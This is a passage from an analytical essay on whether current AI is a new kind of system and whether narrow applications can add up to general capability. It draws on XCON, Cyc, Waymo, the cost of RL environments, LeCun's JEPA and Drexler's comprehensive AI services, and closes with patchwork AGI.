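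### Naming the criterion first

When someone claims that AI is or isn't still the same kind of system, a reader can first ask what criterion they are using. The claim that o3 is a new kind of system is true if training objective defines the kind, but unproven if network layout does. The speaker should also apply the criterion consistently. A sceptic who says that current AI is the old kind because its weights are frozen has to accept that a product with changing weights would be a new kind, even if it had other faults.

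As with "rule-based", the speaker also has to show that the criterion matters for generality. Developers changed the training objective between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and hardly anyone thinks this alone made the model general.

One kind of system may also become another gradually. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence, although both could happen at once. It also estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold each year, due largely to many incremental changes and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. After enough small changes, engineers might have a system that nobody would class with GPT-3, without being able to identify which change made it a different kind.

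### Learning on the job

Learning after deployment is the hardest criterion to apply. It also gives sceptics one of their better arguments, because most people improve at their work by doing it. A new secretary in the hospital's radiology department learns which consultant wants short letters and which clinics rarely answer the phone. A system that cannot learn such things cannot do most human jobs as people do them. Sceptics argue that language models stop learning at release and so are not general, however many tasks they can start.

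Sutton makes the most radical version of this argument. He holds that intelligence is learning from the consequences of one's own actions, and that a language model, trained to imitate what people have written, is the wrong starting point. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argued that human data would not take AI much beyond what humans already know. They proposed agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. These agents would act in the world and be rewarded for measurable results. For example, a health assistant might track a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice according to what had worked.

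In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew on his own attempts to use models as assistants. He compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing notes for the next, who has to play from those notes alone. He argued that no set of notes would be good enough. Patel granted that a model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but said it loses that understanding when the session ends.

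Defenders of current methods reply that a system can get the same benefit without changing its weights during use. It can learn within its context window, as GPT-3 did when it learned a task from a few examples in the prompt. Some 2026 models accept about a million tokens, enough for several long books' worth of instructions, corrections and past work. The system can also store notes and read them later, and the developer can train the next version on the previous version's mistakes.

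Each substitute would help the hospital with its letters. A correction in the context window lasts until the conversation ends or the harness shortens the conversation to make room. A note that Dr Okafor wants no abbreviations lasts as long as somebody keeps the file. Notes work less well when the lesson is hard to put into words, a problem that builders of expert systems had when they interviewed doctors. A file of good past letters partly solves this, because a model can follow examples even if nobody has worked out the rule behind them. But the model still has to find the right examples each time, and reading them may never make it as fluent as practice would.

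Kriuk objects that "the human has been moved, not removed", because a person usually has to choose the prompt, the material for retrieval or the settings for retraining. This objection was stronger against earlier products. Agents can now write and organise some of their own notes, so researchers can measure how much help they need.

Retraining can teach a model skills that notes cannot, but customers normally have to wait for it, and the developer decides what goes in. Some companies have shortened the wait. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, described training its code-completion model on users' reactions to its suggestions and releasing new versions in as little as an hour and a half to two hours. The product as a whole was learning from experience after deployment, although each version of the model had fixed weights. It still did not learn each customer's habits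 the way a secretary learns a department's, because the company trained one model for everybody. Separate updates for every customer would be costly, and each would risk catastrophic forgetting.

Test-time training, which Chollet mentioned as an alternative to o3's method, is an intermediate case. The system adjusts its weights for each task, so they are not frozen in use. But if the developer discards the changes after the task, the system will start the same task next week without anything it learned the first time.

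In 2026, the usual arrangement is a model with fixed weights, a harness that keeps notes and searches old files, and a developer who releases a new model every few months. OpenAI had already listed memory and file search among the capabilities of o3 and o4-mini in their system card, the safety document published with the models. Such a product learns on the job in a limited way if we count the harness, but not if we count only the weights. Either way, there is still the factual question of how much better an agent becomes after six months with one employer, compared with a fresh copy of the same agent and with a person in the same job.

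How much the result matters depends on the definition of general capability, as it did for the simulated brain with frozen connections. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competence in any domain, given enough time and information. That definition excludes a system that cannot learn a new trade. A definition based on the range of tasks a system can do could include one with frozen weights, unless too many of those tasks need months of practice, and nobody has shown how many do.

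### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants to change both the architecture and the training objective. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that a system can't plan unless it can predict the results of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a world model, a network that makes such predictions.

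A robot pushing a trolley towards a swing door needs to predict that the door will open, but not how every reflection on the floor will look. A model trained to predict the pixels of the next video frame would have to try to predict those reflections too. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), leaves such details out. One network turns the present scene *x* into a summary *s*ₓ, and another turns the later scene *y* into a summary *s*ᵧ. A predictor then estimates *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ and the action taken, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and *s*ᵧ. That distance would be zero if the networks gave every scene the same summary, so training must also keep the summaries informative. To choose an action, the system uses its world model to predict the outcomes of several action sequences, then picks the sequence whose outcome scores best on a measure that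 the designers supply.

Meta tested part of the idea in V-JEPA 2 (2025). The company trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan simple movements, such as picking up and putting down an object, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the method works for basic handling of objects, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot acquire enough of the same knowledge in other ways, such as from images or by trying things out with tools.

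A JEPA system has a new training objective and a new arrangement of networks, so LeCun could fairly call it a different kind of system. It might not satisfy Sutton, because its design doesn't require the weights to keep changing in use. It wouldn't satisfy Deutsch either, because the designers still choose what the system minimizes.

### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped make scaling the field's main strategy. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. He hopes to build an eager learner that would go out and learn jobs as a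 bright teenager might, instead of starting with every skill.

Some readers took the interview to mean that scaling was finished. Sutskever corrected this a few days later, writing that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. His position supports the half of part C that says present methods will not reach general capability by growth alone. It does not support the idea that the obstacle is permanent, since he founded a company to overcome it. That company also gives him a commercial interest in the view that ideas now matter more than size. He has not published the idea he thinks is missing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would change the architecture, the training objective or the way a system learns after release.

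## What it costs to add applications one at a time

Until somebody builds the eager learner that Sutskever describes, developers have to pay for many new abilities before release. The price matters to part A of the claim, that people can extend the applications of current AI without limit. "Without limit", or "indefinitely", can mean three things:

- One more: whatever AI already does, people can add another application.
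- All in time: for every application, a day will come when some system covers it.
- Any on request: one system can take up any application when someone asks, with no special preparation.

"One more" is the weak reading of part A. A company that sells a new spreadsheet template every month satisfies it. "All in time" is stronger, but it can be true even if no system ever does everything. If the hospital's software department fulfils every request within a year but the wards send in new ones each week, some requests are always outstanding. "Any on request" is general capability, or slightly more, since a general system only has to do most of the cognitive tasks people can do.

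The strong reading of part A, that people could extend AI to any cognitive task, is compatible with both "all in time" and "any on request". These differ mainly in cost and delay. If each new application takes ten engineers a year, people may get to all of them in time, but if it takes one typed sentence, they already have something close to a general system. Comparing the cost of the thousandth application with that of the first therefore helps distinguish the two cases.

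### A million tasks

Suppose people want a million distinct tasks done, and the frequency of each falls as 1/rank. They want the second most common task half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern, but for tasks it is only an assumption. A system that does the *N* most common tasks handles this share of the demand:

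H(*N*) / H(1,000,000), where H(*N*) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*

H(1,000) is about 7.49 and H(1,000,000) is about 14.39, so the first 1,000 tasks account for 52% of the demand. The first 10,000 account for 68% and the first 100,000 for 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds 16 percentage points, so the last 16 points take another 900,000 tasks.

If every task costs the same to add, the developer will stop long before covering them all. The thousandth task brings in 0.007% of the demand, and the hundred-thousandth brings in a hundredth of that. Adding another task remains technically possible, but at some point nobody will pay for it. This result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of demand. If task frequency fell as 1/rank², the first ten tasks would account for 94% of the demand, and a developer could cover nearly all of it one application at a time.

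Transfer, which is improvement on tasks the system was not trained on, increases the share of demand that each addition covers. Suppose each task the developer adds brings with it nine others of similar frequency, with no extra work. A thousand additions then cover 10,000 tasks, or 68% of the demand instead of 52%. But the next 16 points still require ten times the work, because a fixed bonus doesn't change the shape of the curve. The shape changes only if each addition reduces the work needed for later ones. The table shows the total work in three cases, as a multiple of the work needed for the first task.

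| Tasks covered | Share of demand | Every task costs the same | Cost of the *n*th task falls as 1/√*n* | Cost of the *n*th task falls as 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 1,000 | 62 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 10,000 | 199 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 100,000 | 631 | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 14.4 |

In the last column, cost falls at the same rate as demand, so each unit of money buys the same share of demand from the first task to the last. All million tasks together cost about as much as 14 tasks at the original price. Such a developer is close to "any on request", even if it began by adding tasks one at a time.

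But upkeep limits how many tasks a team can cover. If a team can write or rewrite *w* tasks a year, and a fraction *r* of the existing tasks needs rewriting each year, growth stops at *w*/*r* tasks, when rewriting takes up all the team's capacity. A team that can handle 1,000 tasks a year and has to redo half of its existing ones each year will stop growing at 2,000 tasks, or 57% of the demand.

### XCON

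Digital Equipment Corporation, the manufacturer that used XCON, sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that most orders were unique. Staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where about 90 components should go. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott describes automating this work at Carnegie Mellon University with if-then rules. His prototype took about three person-months, had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the program had 750 rules, so the special cases had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

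In a formal test in late 1979, XCON made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, all of them easy to fix, and Digital began using it in January 1980. Regular use exposed many more gaps. From May to December, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although some of the reports concerned input errors or misunderstandings. Staff also asked for features McDermott had not planned. Configuring an incomplete order without adding the missing parts took about 50 new rules, while following an individual customer's special requirements and arranging the cabinets in a room took another 100 each. McDermott says that the first two additions needed virtually no change to the existing rules, which is good evidence that one more application can be added without changing the kind of system.

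Keeping the rules correct was harder. Digital set up a group of 12 people: a manager, three to collect data on components, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to fit the program into the company's work. The five who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside Digital, Stephen Polit says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital kept adding options to its computers and had to update the rules to match.

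*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had when Digital first received it. The paper adds that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and that Digital was writing a successor in a new language to make maintenance easier.

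| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Complex orders on one VAX model | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over maintenance | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines | Polit |
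| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year | Soloway and colleagues |

The drop to 500 rules in 1980 is a small example of transfer, but people did the generalising. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the program. They removed about 150 rules by cutting repetition, simplifying the program's strategies and finding general rules that could replace several special ones. Later that year two of Digital's engineers extended the program to a second VAX model, which required much of the same knowledge as the first.

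Much less carried over to related jobs. Digital also built XSEL, a program that helped sales staff choose components for a customer. XSEL dealt with the same computers as XCON, but Digital had to train new people to maintain it because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. The company eventually started a training scheme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

XCON was still worth the money. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. So narrow software can pay for itself many times over even if adding the next application costs just as much.

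### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to make all later applications easier to build. He thought that programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias rarely contain such facts, because their authors assume that every reader knows them.

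Lenat did not expect people to enter facts into Cyc forever. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc was supposed to reach a point where it could learn by reading and carry out its own scientific experiments. Liu writes that Lenat's earlier discovery programs had started well but stalled once they had used up their rules of thumb, and that he believed a large enough foundation of knowledge would prevent this. In effect, he was predicting that after a very large initial effort, further additions would take much less work.

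Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and had consumed $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. This averages about 15,000 assertions per person-year, at less than $7 each. The cost per assertion was low, but the project wrongly assumed that enough assertions would produce an ability to learn. Lenat repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, but Liu reports that it never came.

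Cyc did get some benefit from its foundation. In 2016, a company selling it to banks described a search for insider trading in which Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years before. It inferred that they knew each other, using the sort of everyday knowledge Lenat's staff had been writing down. But MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company still interviewed experts and entered documents for each customer. After three decades, a new application of Cyc began much as a new expert system had in 1980.

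This is strong evidence against reaching general capability through hand-entered knowledge, but much weaker evidence about trained systems. Language models now answer questions about tables and peanut butter without anyone listing the answers, even though Lenat had good reason to think people seldom write such things down.

### Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on a trained system rather than written rules like those of XCON and Cyc. Driving in each city counts as one application, so Waymo's expansion is a test of whether later applications cost less. The company served ten US cities in March 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reported a total of 14 on 1 September, after openings in San Diego, Tampa and Denver.

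Waymo repeats some work in each new city, although it does not build a new driving system each time. People first drive the cars manually so that the system can learn local conditions, as they began doing in Sacramento in February (Waymo, 2026). According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company then compares the system's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the AI where necessary. Employees ride before the public does. Waymo says the local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city".

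If so, experience in one city is improving the system's driving in the next, which is transfer. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying this, and it doesn't give the number of peculiarities or engineering hours. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the work needed for each new city is falling as in the last column of the table or hardly falling at all. Opening dates give only a rough indication. Waymo opened four cities to riders on one day in February 2026, which suggests that much of the work is now routine. But Sacramento was not among the 14 cities in September, seven months after the first manual drives. Some of that delay may have nothing to do with the AI, because the company also needs vehicles, depots and the cooperation of local officials.

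Conditions also change with the weather and the vehicle. Denver has snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo designed its sixth-generation system partly for snowier roads. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Hits Summer Break With Coast to Coast Expansion* (2026) describes Hyundai cars that were driving themselves in July with a specialist on board, alongside the older Jaguars and a new model called the Ojai. Preparing each of these three vehicles separately for each of 14 cities would take 42 jobs. It would take only 17 if what the system learns about a city works in any vehicle, and what it learns about a vehicle works in any city. Waymo's description of its driver implies something nearer to 17, and the number of jobs avoided grows as the company adds cities and vehicles.

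People used to contrast Waymo's city-by-city mapping with Tesla's aim of building a car that drives the same way anywhere. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) notes that Waymo now also calls its technology "generalizable." The word is fair if it refers to roads. But even if Waymo eventually reached every large city, its system would still be narrow, because learning to drive in Denver does not help it with other kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter.

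### Buying practice for language models

A language model can already draft the letter, and the hospital's supplier can give it new duties by changing its instructions. But developers still spend heavily on preparing models for particular kinds of work. They buy reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

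One such environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. An automated grader scores each attempt by comparing it with a reference solution. Other environments imitate a holiday-rental site or a financial data terminal. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Office work in common business software is now a major area of growth.

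The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost around $300,000. Training on the tasks costs extra. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company in this market, assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. At those rates, each task adds $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it in five runs.

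On these figures, an application that needs a $20,000 replica and 300 tasks, at $1,000 each plus $2,400 of computing per task, would cost roughly $1.04 million. Without transfer, the first 1,000 applications in the earlier calculation would cost about $1 billion, the first 10,000 about $10 billion and the full million about $1 trillion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer could afford the few thousand most common applications this way, but not the rest.

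Actual purchases seem to be much smaller. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that the company was spending tens of millions a year, and expected developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. At the prices assumed here, $50 million would buy replicas and tasks for about 150 applications. People use language models for far more than 150 kinds of task, so most of this range must come from other sources, chiefly pretraining.

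### Patel's argument from the purchases

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel sees the trade in environments as a sign that general learning is missing. Developers are paying to give their systems particular skills before release, such as using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if the systems will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. Since the developers keep paying, he infers that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

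Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a standard image-classification problem that they could easily train a model for. He thinks this answer misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build one training pipeline for a single laboratory's slides and another for its next small task. A human assistant learns both tasks after a few corrections.

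The example suggests that the million-task calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that customers share a single list of tasks and a developer can spread the cost of each one over everyone who wants it. Many of the tasks Patel has in mind are specific to one employer, and some are needed for only one afternoon. Even wide coverage would also leave gaps in most jobs. If a job consisted of 20 tasks drawn at random from the demand, a system that handled 84% of the demand could do all 20 in only about 3% of jobs.

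Patel responds to people who expect this training to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make systems learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that such a researcher would not need to be good at PowerPoint, so this plan can't explain why developers pay to teach systems consultants' skills.

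The other objection is that even if a system could learn Excel at work, it might be more efficient for it to learn Excel once, before release, than separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

The concession weakens Patel's dilemma more than he allows. Suppose central training in some skill costs $1 million, while a capable learner could acquire it on the job for $100 per customer. With more than 10,000 customers, central training is cheaper, so a sensible developer would pay for it even if its model learned as well as a person does. The purchases that Barber and Denain describe are mostly for skills like this, since thousands of companies use spreadsheets, messaging and customer records. The purchases are therefore little evidence of whether the models could have learned these skills unaided.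 Patel's better evidence is that models still have trouble with the private, local part of a job, which he knows from trying to use them as assistants.

Developers may also be buying environments to teach general skills, as well as to cover particular tasks. If practice in one environment improves work in others, a few hundred environments can serve as exercises, much as a school teaches algebra with problems that no pupil will meet again. Some of the interviews fit this view. A researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. Another person recommended including some tasks that the model always fails, because they become learnable after it has trained on easier ones, though this is transfer only between closely related tasks. Other remarks are less encouraging. For example, one founder observed that mathematics tasks carry over to other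 abilities less well than other kinds of task do. Measuring how far such training carries over requires experiments rather than interviews with people who sell it.

Patel does not think the obstacle is permanent. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks that learning on the job will arrive gradually, with human-level ability perhaps five to ten years away. He disagrees with the optimists about what the next application will cost in the meantime. A developer might train a model on a replica of one hospital's record system and then install it in a second hospital with different software and habits. Patel is right about that model if it needs another replica and another 300 tasks. If a day of corrections from the staff is enough, the training bought for the first hospital prepared the model for more than one application.

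## Whether many narrow systems can add up to general capability

A hospital could buy a separate system for every job and connect them, instead of waiting for one model that learns each department's habits. Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that such a collection would do everything people expect of an AGI, once it covered enough jobs and could add new ones. If he is right, part C of the claim is doubtful, because adding more applications would produce general capability even if nobody built a general machine.

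### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls the complete collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Work divides into tasks. A complicated service consists of simpler services and something that coordinates them.
2. No service needs every ability, so a system with limited abilities can provide each one.
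3. Developing a new service is also work, and it divides into tasks such as finding out what the client wants, designing a system, testing it and correcting it in use.
4. Advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those in step 3.
5. A collection of limited systems can therefore provide any service, including new ones, without a single agent that has all the abilities.

Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. One service would ask the staff what they need, a second would select past records, a third would train several candidate models and a fourth would test them. None of the four would need to be able to read an X-ray. Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he wrote that "automated service development is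 general intelligence".

Step 4 is an assumption, which Drexler introduces with the words "by hypothesis". Someone who thinks computers will never do creative research can reject it. But anyone who holds the strong reading of part A, that people could extend AI to any cognitive task, has already accepted step 4, because developing AI is a cognitive task. That person will find the rest of the argument hard to reject.

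Step 2 also needs care, because a limited job may require broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A system with all that knowledge might still produce only translations. It would then be narrow because its developers chose to limit it, and they could have put the same knowledge to other uses.

### Matching requests to services

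Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service yet performs. To find the right service, software could turn the request into a list of numbers, *q*, and each service into another list, *k*, then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity, (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|). This is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The online retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products this way, among billions of items.

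When no existing service can handle a request, a slower system trains a new one, perhaps by adapting the nearest existing service. If that fails, the request goes to a still broader and slower layer, which does AI research by trying out new designs, training methods and data. The user notices only a delay, and as it shrinks, a collection that eventually covers every application becomes hard to distinguish from one that can take up any application on request.

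A collection of narrow systems needs some part that divides up each job. Similarity search can match a letter to a translator, but it can't by itself work out that a complaint from a patient's daughter calls for a translator, a second look at the scan and advice from the hospital's lawyers. If the part that divides up the job must itself be general, the collection does not show that narrow systems are enough for general capability.

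In 2019 Drexler expected high-level services to coordinate narrower ones by delegating tasks to them. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he instead expects large language models to keep track of the context and direct smaller models with more detailed knowledge. He writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty", and admits that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models might become. His collection of systems now has a broadly capable model at its centre. This still supports the idea that a general system need not contain every skill, but gives less support to the idea that narrow systems alone add up to a general one.

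### What "not general" could still mean

If the collection works anyway and covers every cognitive task people can do, a defender of part C must mean something by "general" other than the range of tasks, such as being a single agent, having its own goals or understanding what it is doing.

The requirement that general capability belong to a single agent is the easiest to test. Drexler's full collection of services would include one that gives users a seamless interface to all the others. A doctor using it could not tell whether one system or ten thousand had answered. An objection based only on the number of parts is about where to draw the boundary of a system. We make the same choice when we decide whether a harness counts as part of a model.

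A better version of the complaint is that dividing work among separate systems loses the connections between pieces of information. The program that reads scans may never see the letters in which several patients mention the same odd symptom, so nobody links the symptom to the scans. This could be a serious weakness, but it is a gap in coverage, because noticing such connections is a task that people do and the collection has failed at it. Researchers could test for this ability, and if the collection passed, the complaint would no longer apply.

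If general capability requires a system to have goals of its own, as Deutsch holds, the collection of narrow systems does not qualify, because it works on whatever its clients request. But on this reading, C no longer limits what work AI can take over, because a hospital manager who needs a correct rota doesn't care whether the system that writes it has its own goals.

Even this version of C has a problem, because it predicts that the growth of narrow AI does not *lead to* general intelligence. Drexler says that the services would include building autonomous agents, including potentially dangerous ones, and that AGI is perhaps best regarded as a branch from the path towards CAIS. If an agent with its own goals is possible at all, and the collection of services can build anything people can build, narrow AI would have led to an AGI in Deutsch's sense too.

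Understanding is harder to define. If it affects performance, as when a doctor realises that an unusual scan has the wrong patient's name on it, a collection of narrow systems without understanding will fail at some tasks. If it doesn't affect performance on any task, people can still argue that the collection lacks it, but no record of what the collection does could settle the argument.

### Tools and agents

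In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen distinguished tools, which give information and leave all action to people, from agents, which act. He argued that agents will win economically because waiting for human approval is slow, and that they will also be more intelligent. A tool that labels scans has to work with the scan it receives, while an agent can ask for another view. The methods that train a system to choose actions can also train it to choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult outside software.

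Drexler accepts part of Gwern's argument. He expects people to let AI make decisions when speed matters, but to keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more and there is time to choose among the options that AI proposes. His collection of services also includes agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Gwern's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a world of pure tools than to CAIS. Products have since become more like agents, as Gwern predicted. Claude Code, for instance, decides which files to read and which tests to run, but it works on tasks that programmers assign, as Drexler expected.

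The argument does little to support part C in any case, because if agents do displace tools, competition will push developers away from narrow systems and towards systems that plan and act across many tasks.

Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of his essays, describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers train models to perform tasks. Drexler accepts that people may build agents with lasting goals of their own, but denies that high capability requires them. He recommends organising large projects the way human institutions do, with competing models proposing plans, other models criticising them, people choosing among them, and specialised systems carrying out the parts within fixed budgets.

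Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with realising before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services and not as one inscrutable agent. That fairly describes what customers buy, but it is less accurate about what is inside the products, since many of them run on the same few general models.

### One broad model or many specialised ones

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after Drexler's 2019 report, objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses. The post's author had read the report as describing developers who train a model from scratch for each task, but allows that Drexler may not have intended this. If one broad model is better and cheaper than many specialized ones, few developers will build the specialized ones.

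*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., Microsoft, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine, on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 got about 82% right. The researchers then raised its score to 90.2%, above Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%, without changing GPT-4's weights. They gave it solved questions similar to each new one, had it reason step by step and took a vote over five attempts with the answer options shuffled.

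The result is weaker evidence against specialisation than it appears. Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with extra medical training, and GPT-4 may simply have been better than the general model underneath it. The prompting method also drew on a stock of medical questions, so some of the specialisation was in the prompting.

OpenAI reported a similar reversal in programming in 2025. It had prepared a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using a hand-designed strategy for generating, grouping and selecting solutions. This system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. The later o3 had no such strategy and scored about 396 on the same problems with the same submission limit, enough for a gold medal. This suggests that hand-built specialisation can lose its value within months, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 had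 also received more reinforcement learning.

Specialised models have done best where the data are not text. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, achieved a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in an international assessment in 2020. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It would not make sense to replace either with a chatbot. But people can't predict protein shapes unaided, so a system can match them without this skill, and a general agent can run AlphaFold as a biologist does. Even in weather forecasting, models are becoming broader. Microsoft pretrained Aurora (2025) on over a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to separate tasks such as forecasting air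 pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths.

Small specialised models can also cost less to run. Google reported in 2025 that MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on the same kind of exam questions. That was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimated in the same year, without a trial, that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open-source agents. The large model would still handle planning and the less predictable requests.

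Drexler also argues from the computing needed for training, which is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase both together, so the computing needed grows with the square of the model's size. The computing used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. Together, the 10,000 small models would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large one.

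The specialists would also need a hundred times as much data in total. If each model had its own text, there probably wouldn't be enough. If they shared it, each would spend much of its training on the same grammar and common facts. Developers can avoid this waste by starting all the specialists from one pretrained model, but the specialists are then adaptations of a general system. Drexler says his figures cover only computing. He thinks a shortage of people who know both a field and how to train models has held back specialist models, and he expects AI assistants to ease that shortage.

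Falling prices for general models make narrow systems less attractive to build. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of a fixed level of language-model performance has dropped five- to tenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a general model that costs ten times as much as a narrow system today will match the narrow system's current price in 12 to 17 months. The narrow system may get cheaper too, but the saving per task shrinks, and someone still has to build and maintain it.

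*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) rejects the search for one model that is best at every task, comparing it to making a general practitioner perform brain surgery. The comparison is useful advice for buying AI, but general capability does not require being the best at everything. Neurosurgeons and general practitioners are all generally intelligent, and they used that intelligence to learn their specialities.

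### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a "patchwork AGI" as a group of agents that has general capability even though none of its members is an AGI. In the paper's example, agent A has to produce a financial report. It asks agent B to find market news and company filings, agent C to extract revenue and income from the filings, and agent D to write and run code that analyses the trends. A then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

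They expect businesses to favour such groups, since a top model costs too much for most jobs and businesses buy something good enough. Shared protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another would let any agent find and use the others. General capability could then emerge slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced better software for assigning the work.

If this happened, people would have built a general system by extending AI one application at a time, without any component becoming a different kind of system. Parts A and B of the claim would be true of the components, while part C would be false of the whole. The scenario does not quite show that *narrow* systems can add up to AGI, though, because an agent can fall short of AGI and still be broad. Tomašev and colleagues say the agents may be copies of one base model. In their example, agents B, C and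 D might differ only in their tools and instructions, and a single model with all the tools might be able to produce the report by itself.

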